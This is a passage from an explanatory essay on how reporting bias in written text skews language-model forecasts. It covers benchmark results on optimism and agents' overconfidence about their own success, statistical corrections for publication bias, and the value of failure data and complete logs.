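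*OptimismBench* compares 11 base models with their post-trained versions. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and pretraining, so later training accounts for the difference between them.

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew after post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
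| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training raised the estimates of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points and lowered those of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the difference comes from the developers' aims, because Llama's post-training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness, but they haven't tested this.

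The comparison is weaker for a few pairs. The base version of Mistral-Small-24B gave a readable answer only 11% of the time, and the base versions of the two Llama-3.1 models did so about 60% of the time. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so its numbers may reflect the format of the prompt as much as anything it learned about exams or shops.

Base models also vary, from −33.7 to +16.1, and differences in their training text could explain some of that. But the four Qwen3 base models differ by up to 28 points, and they presumably learned from similar text. Training text is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

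Two other results suggest that the skew comes from a general tendency in how models answer. If it came from selective reporting, it should vary with the subject, because people report some kinds of outcome much more selectively than others. Across the 16 models, the subject accounted for less than 4% of the variation in skew, and the choice of model for 35%. The language of the question also mattered little. Among 17 models tested in six languages, differences between models were nearly five times as large as differences between languages.

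*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Models approved too many proposals, and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B were almost equally lenient. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, at least in this model. Published papers mostly describe ideas that worked, so pretraining on them could also make models lenient.

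A stricter prompt made both versions reject most proposals instead. The base model identified 98.7% of the weak proposals but only 3.4% of the strong ones, and the post-trained model identified 89.3% of the weak ones and 17.2% of the strong ones. The prompt changed how readily the models approved a proposal, but it didn't make them good judges of quality.

Neither test can measure how much each source contributes to a wrong forecast. *OptimismBench* has matched pairs of models but no real outcomes, and *SoundnessBench* compares models' judgements with expert opinion. Cruz and colleagues' census study had both matched pairs and real outcomes, but it measured whether models were too sure or not sure enough, not whether they favoured the desirable answer.

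### Leaning towards "yes" and towards change

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and subtracted each outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. On average, Claude Sonnet overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.

Reporting bias could explain the models' lean toward "yes", since "yes" usually means that something happened, and people write about events more than about their absence. Uncertainty alone would also produce this lean. If 30% of the events happen, a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% will overestimate "yes" by 20 points without believing that change is likely. In Spiro's data, events that the models put at about 50% did happen less than half the time.

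Spiro argues that the models inherited the error from human writing. Across five subjects, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. But a correlation over only five subjects can easily change, and for later questions it was −0.28. The models and the forecasters also answered mostly the same questions, so if few of the 16 technology events that people had expected took place, both would make the same error, whatever the models had learned from people.

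Yes-or-no wording can also change a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to the same questions in a neutral A-or-B format and in a yes-or-no format. In English, the yes-or-no format raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. "No" became more common even when the question was whether the model disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of ten leading models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features such as the answer word or the order of the options. Researchers therefore can't treat a lean towards "yes" or "no" as a belief about the world unless they also ask the reverse question.

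Models lean differently on questions about future scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaned strongly in opposite directions, while GPT-5.4 leaned only slightly. All six models they tested were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen.

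The six models also dated advances too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months. At least some of this apparent pessimism about progress comes from how the test's advances were selected. The test includes only advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allows for later dates will look too pessimistic. It leaves out advances that people expected in 2025 but that still haven't appeared.

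Evidence from household surveys is mixed on whether newer models expect too much change. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict people's jobs, spending and beliefs from their earlier survey answers. In one task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted that 94% to 100% of them would be, so they expected too little change. The models had to name a single outcome for each worker, which encourages this error, as it did in the yes-or-no questions about marijuana use.

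The same models overestimated how strongly people respond to an event or a policy. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of a permanent 10% rise in income, while the three models predicted 30% to 40%. This resembles the exaggerated treatment effects in simulated experiments. A planner who uses a model to compare policies may therefore get a reasonable picture of life without a policy but an inflated estimate of its effect.

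### Forecasts of their own success

Models overestimate success most consistently when they predict whether they will complete a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks as agents, working through many steps on their own. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success at several points during the work and again after reading the finished code.

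| Model | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Agents' confidence fell during the work and rose again once the code was finished. The fall was nearly the same for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so it was little help in predicting the outcome. By the three-quarter point, Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic. The finished code seems to have reassured the reviewers because it looked plausible. In one case where the code failed, an agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, while another that was shown the code gave 82%.

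Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overestimate by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for working and broken code by almost the same amount, so the model became less optimistic but no better at spotting failures. The models were also overconfident about each other's work, and Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own, so bias toward their own code doesn't explain the results.

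Differences in ability account for much of the variation in how far models overestimate their success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing each of 100 computer tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Adding these errors to the actual success rates gives average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The forecasts differ by 9 points, while the success rates range from 42% to 73%. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on such tasks, which raised its success rate by 13 points but lowered its average forecast by only about 3.

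Such tests may exaggerate the problem. Researchers choose tasks that are hard for current models, since a test that every model passes is useless. The description of a bug doesn't show that it was chosen for its difficulty, so a forecaster with accurate ideas about ordinary programming would be overconfident on these tasks.

That explanation doesn't apply to an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), where models could learn from their own results. Each model was offered nine work contracts in a row, and gained a dollar for each accepted contract it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. After repeated failures, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% at the end. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models,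 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose.

Similar overestimates appear in long searches and in research. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but 31% of the attempts succeeded. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), research agents predicted a range for their program's score before running it. The score fell inside the range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the setup, and the scores outside it were mostly below it. The ranges didn't improve over the course of a run.

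A model can't learn its own success rate from its corpus, because people wrote that text before the model existed. The nearest evidence in the corpus is people's accounts of fixing similar bugs, which usually end with the fix that worked. Post-training could add to the model's optimism if it rewards answers that sound confident. The studies of agents' confidence tested finished models without also testing their base versions, so they can't separate the two causes.

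Further training can also reduce such errors if it uses real outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that learned from whether their attempts succeeded. In one check before this training, the agent's most probable first estimate was 50% on all 64 tasks. When a task it would solve was paired with one it would fail, its first-step estimate was higher for the solvable task 56% of the time before training and 64% to 70% of the time afterwards.

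Igoe and colleagues similarly trained models on their biology hypotheses with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is correct. This corrected the models' pessimism and moved their average estimate close to 50%, the share of hypotheses that were true. In an unfamiliar field, a trained model's estimates stayed on the same scale, but it couldn't rank the hypotheses well. Its average would therefore be right only in fields where about half of the hypotheses are true, and would be far too high if only one in ten were true.

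## Correcting for what was never written

Few forecasting questions come with known outcomes for training, as the biology hypotheses did, and written accounts don't show how biased they are. Correcting the bias therefore requires other information, such as the wording of sentences, patterns across many studies, failures published later, complete records, or knowledge of the source.

### What sentences take for granted

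Writers seldom state ordinary outcomes, so Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for them in what writers assume. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break.

This remedy requires only text, but a lot of it. An earlier attempt to collect such rules from a corpus found too few suitable sentences. Shwartz and Choi suspected that language models could overcome this shortage because they can score sentences that nobody has written.

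They tested the idea on the questions that ask for the more likely cause or effect of an event. For the girl who found a bug in her cereal, the basic method scored sentences such as "As a result, she lost her appetite" for each possible answer, and chose the answer whose sentence the model rated most probable. The extended method added sentences expressing surprise, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". If the model had learned what people expect, it should assign that sentence a higher probability than one expressing surprise that she did not pour milk into the bowl.

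| Model | Accuracy, basic method | Accuracy with surprise sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-2, small | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-2, largest | 61% | 60% |
| XLNet, small | 55% | 49% |
| XLNet, large | 43% | 42% |

Accuracy fell for four of the five models, although most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Shwartz and Choi trace the drop to negation. One model rated it plausible that a man "ran out of onions" and yet "the cook's eyes did not water", which counted as support for the wrong answer. Onions and watering eyes often appear together in text, and the model gave little weight to the word "not".

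Those models are from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may handle negation better, but two other weaknesses would remain. A surprise sentence shows the direction of an expectation but not its strength, since people would say "but it didn't break" whether glasses break 60% or 95% of the time. The expectation can also be wrong. The couple who knew small planes only from headlines about crashes might well write "We went up in a small plane, but we landed safely", and a program that relied on the "but" would infer that small planes usually crash.

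### Dividing by the reporting ratio

An analyst who knows the reporting ratio can correct for it with a single division. Dividing method A's odds in text, 7.5, by its true ratio of 5 gives odds of 1.5, or 60%, which is correct. An analyst who guessed a ratio of 2.5 would get odds of 3, or 75%, and one who guessed 10 would get 43%. Being wrong by a factor of two therefore shifts the estimate by 15 to 17 points here.

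Dividing both methods' odds by 5 lowers A's estimate to 60% and B's from 44% to 14%, and dividing both by the same number can never change their order. To compare the methods, an analyst also has to know that B's users, unlike A's, write up failures more readily than successes. Even with that knowledge, too small a correction can leave A looking better. With a ratio of 2.5 for A (instead of 5) and 0.4 for B (instead of 0.2), the estimates are 75% and 67%.

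Statisticians estimate such ratios with selection models, which separately describe the results that all studies would produce and the chance that a study with a given result gets published. The two are hard to distinguish using only published results. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, prove that either of two kinds of evidence is enough to do so.

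One is a set of replications. Without selection, a study and its exact replication are two draws from the same lottery, so "significant, then not significant" should be as common as the reverse. Suppose that 200 pairs of studies fall into each of these groups. If journals publish every significant original but only 10% of the others, the published record will contain 200 pairs of the first sort and 20 of the reverse. The imbalance of 10 to 1 is exactly the ratio of the publication rates. In general, for any two results a and b,

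p(b) ÷ p(a) = f(b, a) ÷ f(a, b)

Here p is the chance of publication, and f(b, a) is how often a published study found b and its replication found a. The method assumes that selection affected only the original studies. That is reasonable for a project that replicates a fixed list of papers and reports every result, but not if researchers publish replications mainly when they contradict the original finding.

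The other kind of evidence is variation in how precise the studies are. Take the invented training courses again, and suppose that only significant improvements get published. The average published effects, in standard deviations, would be:

| People per group | Useless course | Course with a true effect of 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 800 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Without selection, each column would show the same figure in every row. With selection, the published effect of the useless course halves each time study size quadruples, while the useful course's levels off at its true effect. A selection model estimates both the true effects and the strength of the selection from this pattern. This requires assuming that true effects don't depend on study size. If researchers run small studies where they have good reason to expect large effects, the same pattern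 can appear without any selection.

A common shortcut is to fit a straight line relating published effects to their standard errors. Andrews and Kasy show that this is a valid test for selection, but the corrected effect people often read from the line can be misleading because selection makes the relationship nonlinear.

They applied their methods to four literatures. In experimental economics and psychology, significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, which is close to the rough ratio from comparing psychology's Registered Reports with its standard papers. In research on the minimum wage, studies that found significant job losses were about 3 times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. In research on deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested that insignificant results were more likely to be published,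 but it was too uncertain to rule out no selection at all. Using one field's ratio to correct another could therefore make estimates less accurate than leaving them uncorrected.

Both methods find only the ratio between publication rates, not the rates themselves, but the correction needs nothing more.

Selection models depend on the published results being honest. The basic model can account for a researcher who runs many separate analyses and submits only the significant ones, but not for one who inflates a result. The antidepressant articles that dropped their trial's main measure would therefore be hard to correct. Most of the text about outcomes that a language model is trained on also consists of stories, which have no effect size or standard error. Selection models can produce a better estimate of a treatment's effect to give a language model, but they can do little to improve its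 estimate of how often database migrations fail.

### Adding the failures

People could correct for missing failures by writing them up. Chemistry is a natural place to try this because chemists run many reactions that don't work and publish few of them. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* lists the missing failures among the known limits of the field's data and suggests collecting them with electronic lab notebooks, which store everything in a systematic format.

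Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, tested what failures add. Their starting point was a language model that had learned to predict the products of reactions from about 396,000 entries in US patents, which record almost only successes. They then trained it further on a narrow class of reactions, in which an atom such as bromine attaches to one position on a ring-shaped molecule, and compared two methods:

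- Ordinary further training showed the model successful reactions only.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, also used 748 failures. A second, simpler model learned to tell successes from failures, and its verdict on each predicted product served as the reward.

They ran both with 220 successful reactions and again with only 22, and measured how often the model then named the right product.

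| Successful reactions in training | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |

With 22 successes, ordinary training did not improve on the starting model, so the gain of nearly 4 points came from the failures. With 220 successes, the model did better without the failures. These figures are averages over five random divisions of the data. In one division, the second model classified only 64% of test reactions correctly, and training on its outputs gave the worst result of the five. Toniato and colleagues warn that the training is unstable and needs careful tuning.

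A computer generated the failures in this experiment by moving the atom to a wrong position in the known product. Toniato and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with real laboratory results, counting a reaction as failed if its yield was 1% or less. When there were few successes to learn from, the model trained on failures scored 64.4%, against 61.0% for the model trained without them, on the data the team used to choose its settings. On the final test, the scores were 44.1% and 42.7%. The final test gives the better estimate of the gain a new user could expect.

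These experiments don't test whether the model knows how often reactions work. The researchers measured how accurately it named the products of successful reactions. Failures helped because they showed the model which plausible products are wrong. The training set with 22 successes and 748 failures has a success rate of 3% only because the researchers assembled it that way.

For outcome statistics, the number of added failures matters as much as their content. Method A's 68 accounts include 60 successes, so they would give the correct success rate of 60% if its users wrote up 32 more failures. If a new journal of failures brought in 112 more instead, the rate would drop to 33%, and the method would look worse than it is. An appeal for failures does not specify how many are needed.

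Some failures are also more informative than others. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. It proposes a test in which models forecast clinical trials after reading about related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure explained. The paper predicts that reading only about successes would make the forecasts worse than no extra reading, and that failures would help most when sorted by cause. Nobody appears to have run the test. The paper also acknowledges that publishing many careless failure reports could be worse than publishing none.

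### Records that include every case

A record that includes every case has no reporting bias, because the reporting rate is 100% for every outcome. Trial registers come close, and so do execution traces, which automatically log each step a program took, whether or not it finished.

Such records need not be large. Suppose a team logs 20 runs of method A and 20 of method B. On average, 12 runs of A and 16 of B will succeed. The standard 95% intervals for those results are 39% to 78% for A and 58% to 92% for B. These intervals are wide, but they exclude the 88% for A and 44% for B that the accounts suggest. B will have more successes than A about 89% of the time, A will have more about 6% of the time, and the rest will be ties.

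How the team uses the 40 runs matters. If it adds them to the pile of accounts, as a corpus would, the accounts outweigh them:

| Basis of the estimate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts as written | 88% | 44% |
| Accounts, both odds divided by 5 | 60% | 14% |
| Accounts and logged runs added together | 82% | 63% |
| Logged runs alone | 60% | 80% |

Adding the runs together leaves the two methods in the wrong order. The team should take the rates from the logs and use the accounts for other purposes, such as explaining why a run failed. It can also measure reporting habits by dividing the odds of success in text by the logged odds, which gives 7.5 ÷ 1.5 = 5 for A and 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 for B. The team could then use one of these ratios to correct the accounts of a third method without logs, if it has good reason to think that users of that method report their runs the way users of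 A or of B do. With only 20 runs, the ratios are rough. If 14 runs of A had succeeded by luck instead of 12, its ratio would be 3.2.

Real records have gaps too, and a register of clinical trials needs a lot of work before it yields a usable set of outcomes. Koyun's benchmark began with 30,119 completed trials that had posted results and ended with 7,207. The rest had no comparison group, too few patients, or results in a form that did not allow a comparison. A check of 100 random comparisons from the first version found that only 76 had paired the right groups. Some of the others compared two doses of the same drug. After repairs, 96 out of 100 were valid. The errors had inflated the language model's results. When the prompt included the group descriptions posted with the results, the benefit that Claude Sonnet 5 got from knowing the treatment was 0.39 on Koyun's scale before the repairs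 and 0.27 after them.

A complete record also has to contain the right information. The register that Koyun used to train a simulator included all the outcomes, but information about which drug a trial tested did not improve the simulator's predictions. Counting every case gives good rates for familiar kinds of case, but it isn't enough to predict what a new drug will do.

Execution traces have different weaknesses. A program can do the wrong thing without raising an error, so a migration that loses a column of data may appear in the log as a success. A crash that takes down the whole machine may also destroy the log, so the worst failures may be missing, as with the closed mutual funds. Companies usually keep their logs private, and those that share them may have little to hide. Traces also cover only the runs that somebody chose to start, so they are as open to confounding as any other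 record of people's choices.

Short logs are of little use for estimating how often rare disasters happen. At 95% confidence, twenty runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 14%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an accident.

### Telling the model the base rate or the source

Logged rates help a forecast only if they reach the model. It is simple to put them in the prompt, and models do use them. When a scenario in *OptimismBench* stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. For most questions, however, nobody has a rate to state. A model might instead learn which sources to trust and give less weight to the others.

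Some experiments suggest that training can teach this. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, worked with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases:

1. They trained the model on definitions, such as that a certain alias stood for Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
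2. They trained the model further on definitions of new aliases, again with the two strings but without any questions or answers.
3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had come with the more reliable string. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded this difference, so the model had already learned how much to learn from each source. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. When the string predicted accuracy only half the time, the model ignored it. When the string predicted accuracy 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions from the reliable source more readily than true ones from the unreliable source.

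*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result. In its experiment, two news sources described fictional chatbots differently, and the fine-tuned model learned to repeat the description from whichever source had been right more often.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues stress that these are toy data sets. They also warn that a widespread error could make a bad source look reliable, because a model can judge a source only by how well it agrees with other text. In one test, definitions with a string the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable string, and this result remains unexplained.

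Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) show in *Formality is Favored* that this worry is realistic. They gave a model conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, written in different styles. The model preferred facts from newspaper-style texts to those from social media posts 61% of the time, and facts from correctly spelled texts to those from poorly spelled ones 60% of the time. To find out where such preferences come from, they attributed some statements to made-up newspapers and varied how often the rest of the training data agreed with each newspaper. The model came to prefer the newspaper that agreed with the majority. If most texts about a method describe successes, a model that learns this way would favor those texts over the rare source that reports failures.

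Developers can also label each training document with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more from the same amount of data when each document was preceded by its website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. The paper suggests that models may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that the labels may merely help them organise the text, without any idea of quality. Labels for a document's topic worked about as well, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

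A model could judge the accuracy of every source correctly and still get the success rate wrong, because accurate sources can leave cases out. All 68 accounts of method A are true, so a model that weighted sources only by accuracy would accept them all and estimate a success rate of 88%. To do better, it would have to learn that a source can be accurate about the cases it covers while leaving out most of the failures. None of the experiments tested whether models can learn this.

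Experiments on trained models have tested how they treat sources named in the prompt, with mixed results. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news site had given a different figure and recorded how much the model changed its answer. The correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. The site's popularity had about twice as much influence, which was still weak. Larger and newer models were better at rejecting false figures, but not at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

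The design may have made the models look worse than they are. The researchers produced the figures by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, whatever the source. A model that detected a threefold error would be right to ignore the figure, even from an excellent newspaper. But the models also made little use of their own ratings of the sources. When they were asked to rate each site first, their ratings agreed moderately well with expert ratings (a correlation of 0.41), but the changes in their answers then followed reliability only a little more closely (a correlation of 0.09).

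Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found much clearer preferences. They showed 13 openly available models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, and asked which value was right. Eleven of the models trusted both governments and newspapers more than private individuals and social media accounts. The preferences were probably clearer than in the study of news sites because the sources were of obviously different kinds and the models had no knowledge of their own about the invented subjects. Models seem to distinguish between kinds of source more easily than between good and poor newspapers.

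Repetition overturned the models' preference for a government table over one from a social media account. When the social media table appeared twice, all the models moved strongly towards it, even though both copies named the same account. When it appeared once but listed two accounts as sources, the models still preferred the government's table. Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but did not remove it. In one small model, extra training combined with a prompt to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79%. This is a problem for correcting reporting bias because text repeats favourable outcomes more often. Journal articles cite positive antidepressant trials about three times as often as negative ones, so an assistant that searches the literature will encounter the successes more often.

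Stating a source's reliability as a number also has unpredictable effects. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. By the study's measure, a Gemma model followed the wrong answer 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of the time, respectively. A Claude model followed it at nearly the same rate at 20% and 50%, but 20.3% of the time at 90%. Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high figures at similar rates. Following a source that is right 90% of the time is often sensible, so the test shows how strongly models respond to the number, not whether they respond correctly.

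Bayes' rule gives the correct response. Suppose a question has four options, a source names one of them, and its errors are spread evenly over the others. If the source is right with probability r, the odds of the option it names should change by a factor of

3r ÷ (1 − r)

A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so the factor is 1 and the hint gives no information. If the source is never right, the factor is 0 and a sensible reader would rule out the option it names. The two models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) moved substantially towards the named option in both cases, and they moved further for a source that was right 1% of the time than for one that was right 5% of the time.

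Models don't reliably ignore a source when told to, either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two documents and were told to disregard the unreliable one. That document still influenced 20% to 29% of GPT-4o's summaries and 9% to 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, depending on the documents. So a user who writes "successes are five times as likely to be reported, so allow for that" can't be confident that the model will divide by 5. Doing the division outside the model and supplying the result is safer.

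### Choosing the plan with the highest forecast

These errors matter more when somebody uses the forecasts to choose between plans. A planner who asks a model to rate many plans and takes the one with the highest forecast tends to favor good plans, but also plans whose successes people over-report.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model forecasts the success of 20 plans by repeating the odds in text, which are the true odds multiplied by the reporting ratio. The average plan succeeds half the time and has a reporting ratio of 1, so the forecasts have no bias overall. The true odds and the reporting ratios vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural logarithmic scale. The plan with the highest forecast will then typically have a forecast success rate of about 93% but a true rate of about 79%, because half of its lead on the logarithmic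 scale comes from reporting. The plan that is really the best would succeed about 87% of the time.

A longer list of plans makes the planner underestimate failures by more. With 1,000 plans, the winner's forecast success rate is about 99% and its true rate is about 91%, so failures are about nine times as common as expected. With 20 plans, they were three times as common.

A planner who knew these spreads could halve the log-odds of every forecast, which would lower 93% to 79%. This corrects the planner's expectations but leaves the plans in the same order, so the planner would still choose the same one. Improving the order requires information about individual plans. Logging runs of only the leading candidates would leave out method B, at 44%. Some of the runs should therefore go to plans that look mediocre in text, especially standard ones whose users write mostly when something goes wrong.

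Harms need separate treatment, because reporting distorts them in two directions: people write up the serious ones and seldom mention the trivial ones. Suppose that a database migration can cause a serious outage, or leave a program slightly slower, or have no side effect at all:

| Result of the migration | True share | Share that people write about | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious outage | 0.1% | 50% | 6.4% |
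| Slightly slower program | 30% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| No side effect | 69.9% | 1% | 89.7% |

The accounts overstate the risk of an outage by a factor of 64 and understate the risk of a slowdown by a factor of nearly 8. If an outage wastes 1,000 hours of work and a slowdown wastes 10, the true expected loss per migration is 1 hour from outages and 3 hours from slowdowns. Estimates based on the accounts would be 64 hours and less than half an hour. A planner who believed the accounts would be willing to spend 20 hours per migration on preventing outages but would refuse to spend one hour on a test that prevented the slowdown.

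A model asked what could go wrong will tend to list the problems people write about and omit duller ones, such as slower queries. It helps to name the duller effects and ask for the probability of each, although the estimates may still be too low. Logs will show a slowdown only if somebody decided beforehand to record running times.

Experience corrects overestimates of a plan's success more reliably than overestimates of its danger. If people choose a plan because texts exaggerate its success, it disappoints them and leaves a record of its real performance. But they reject a plan when texts exaggerate its dangers, so nobody finds out that it was safe.
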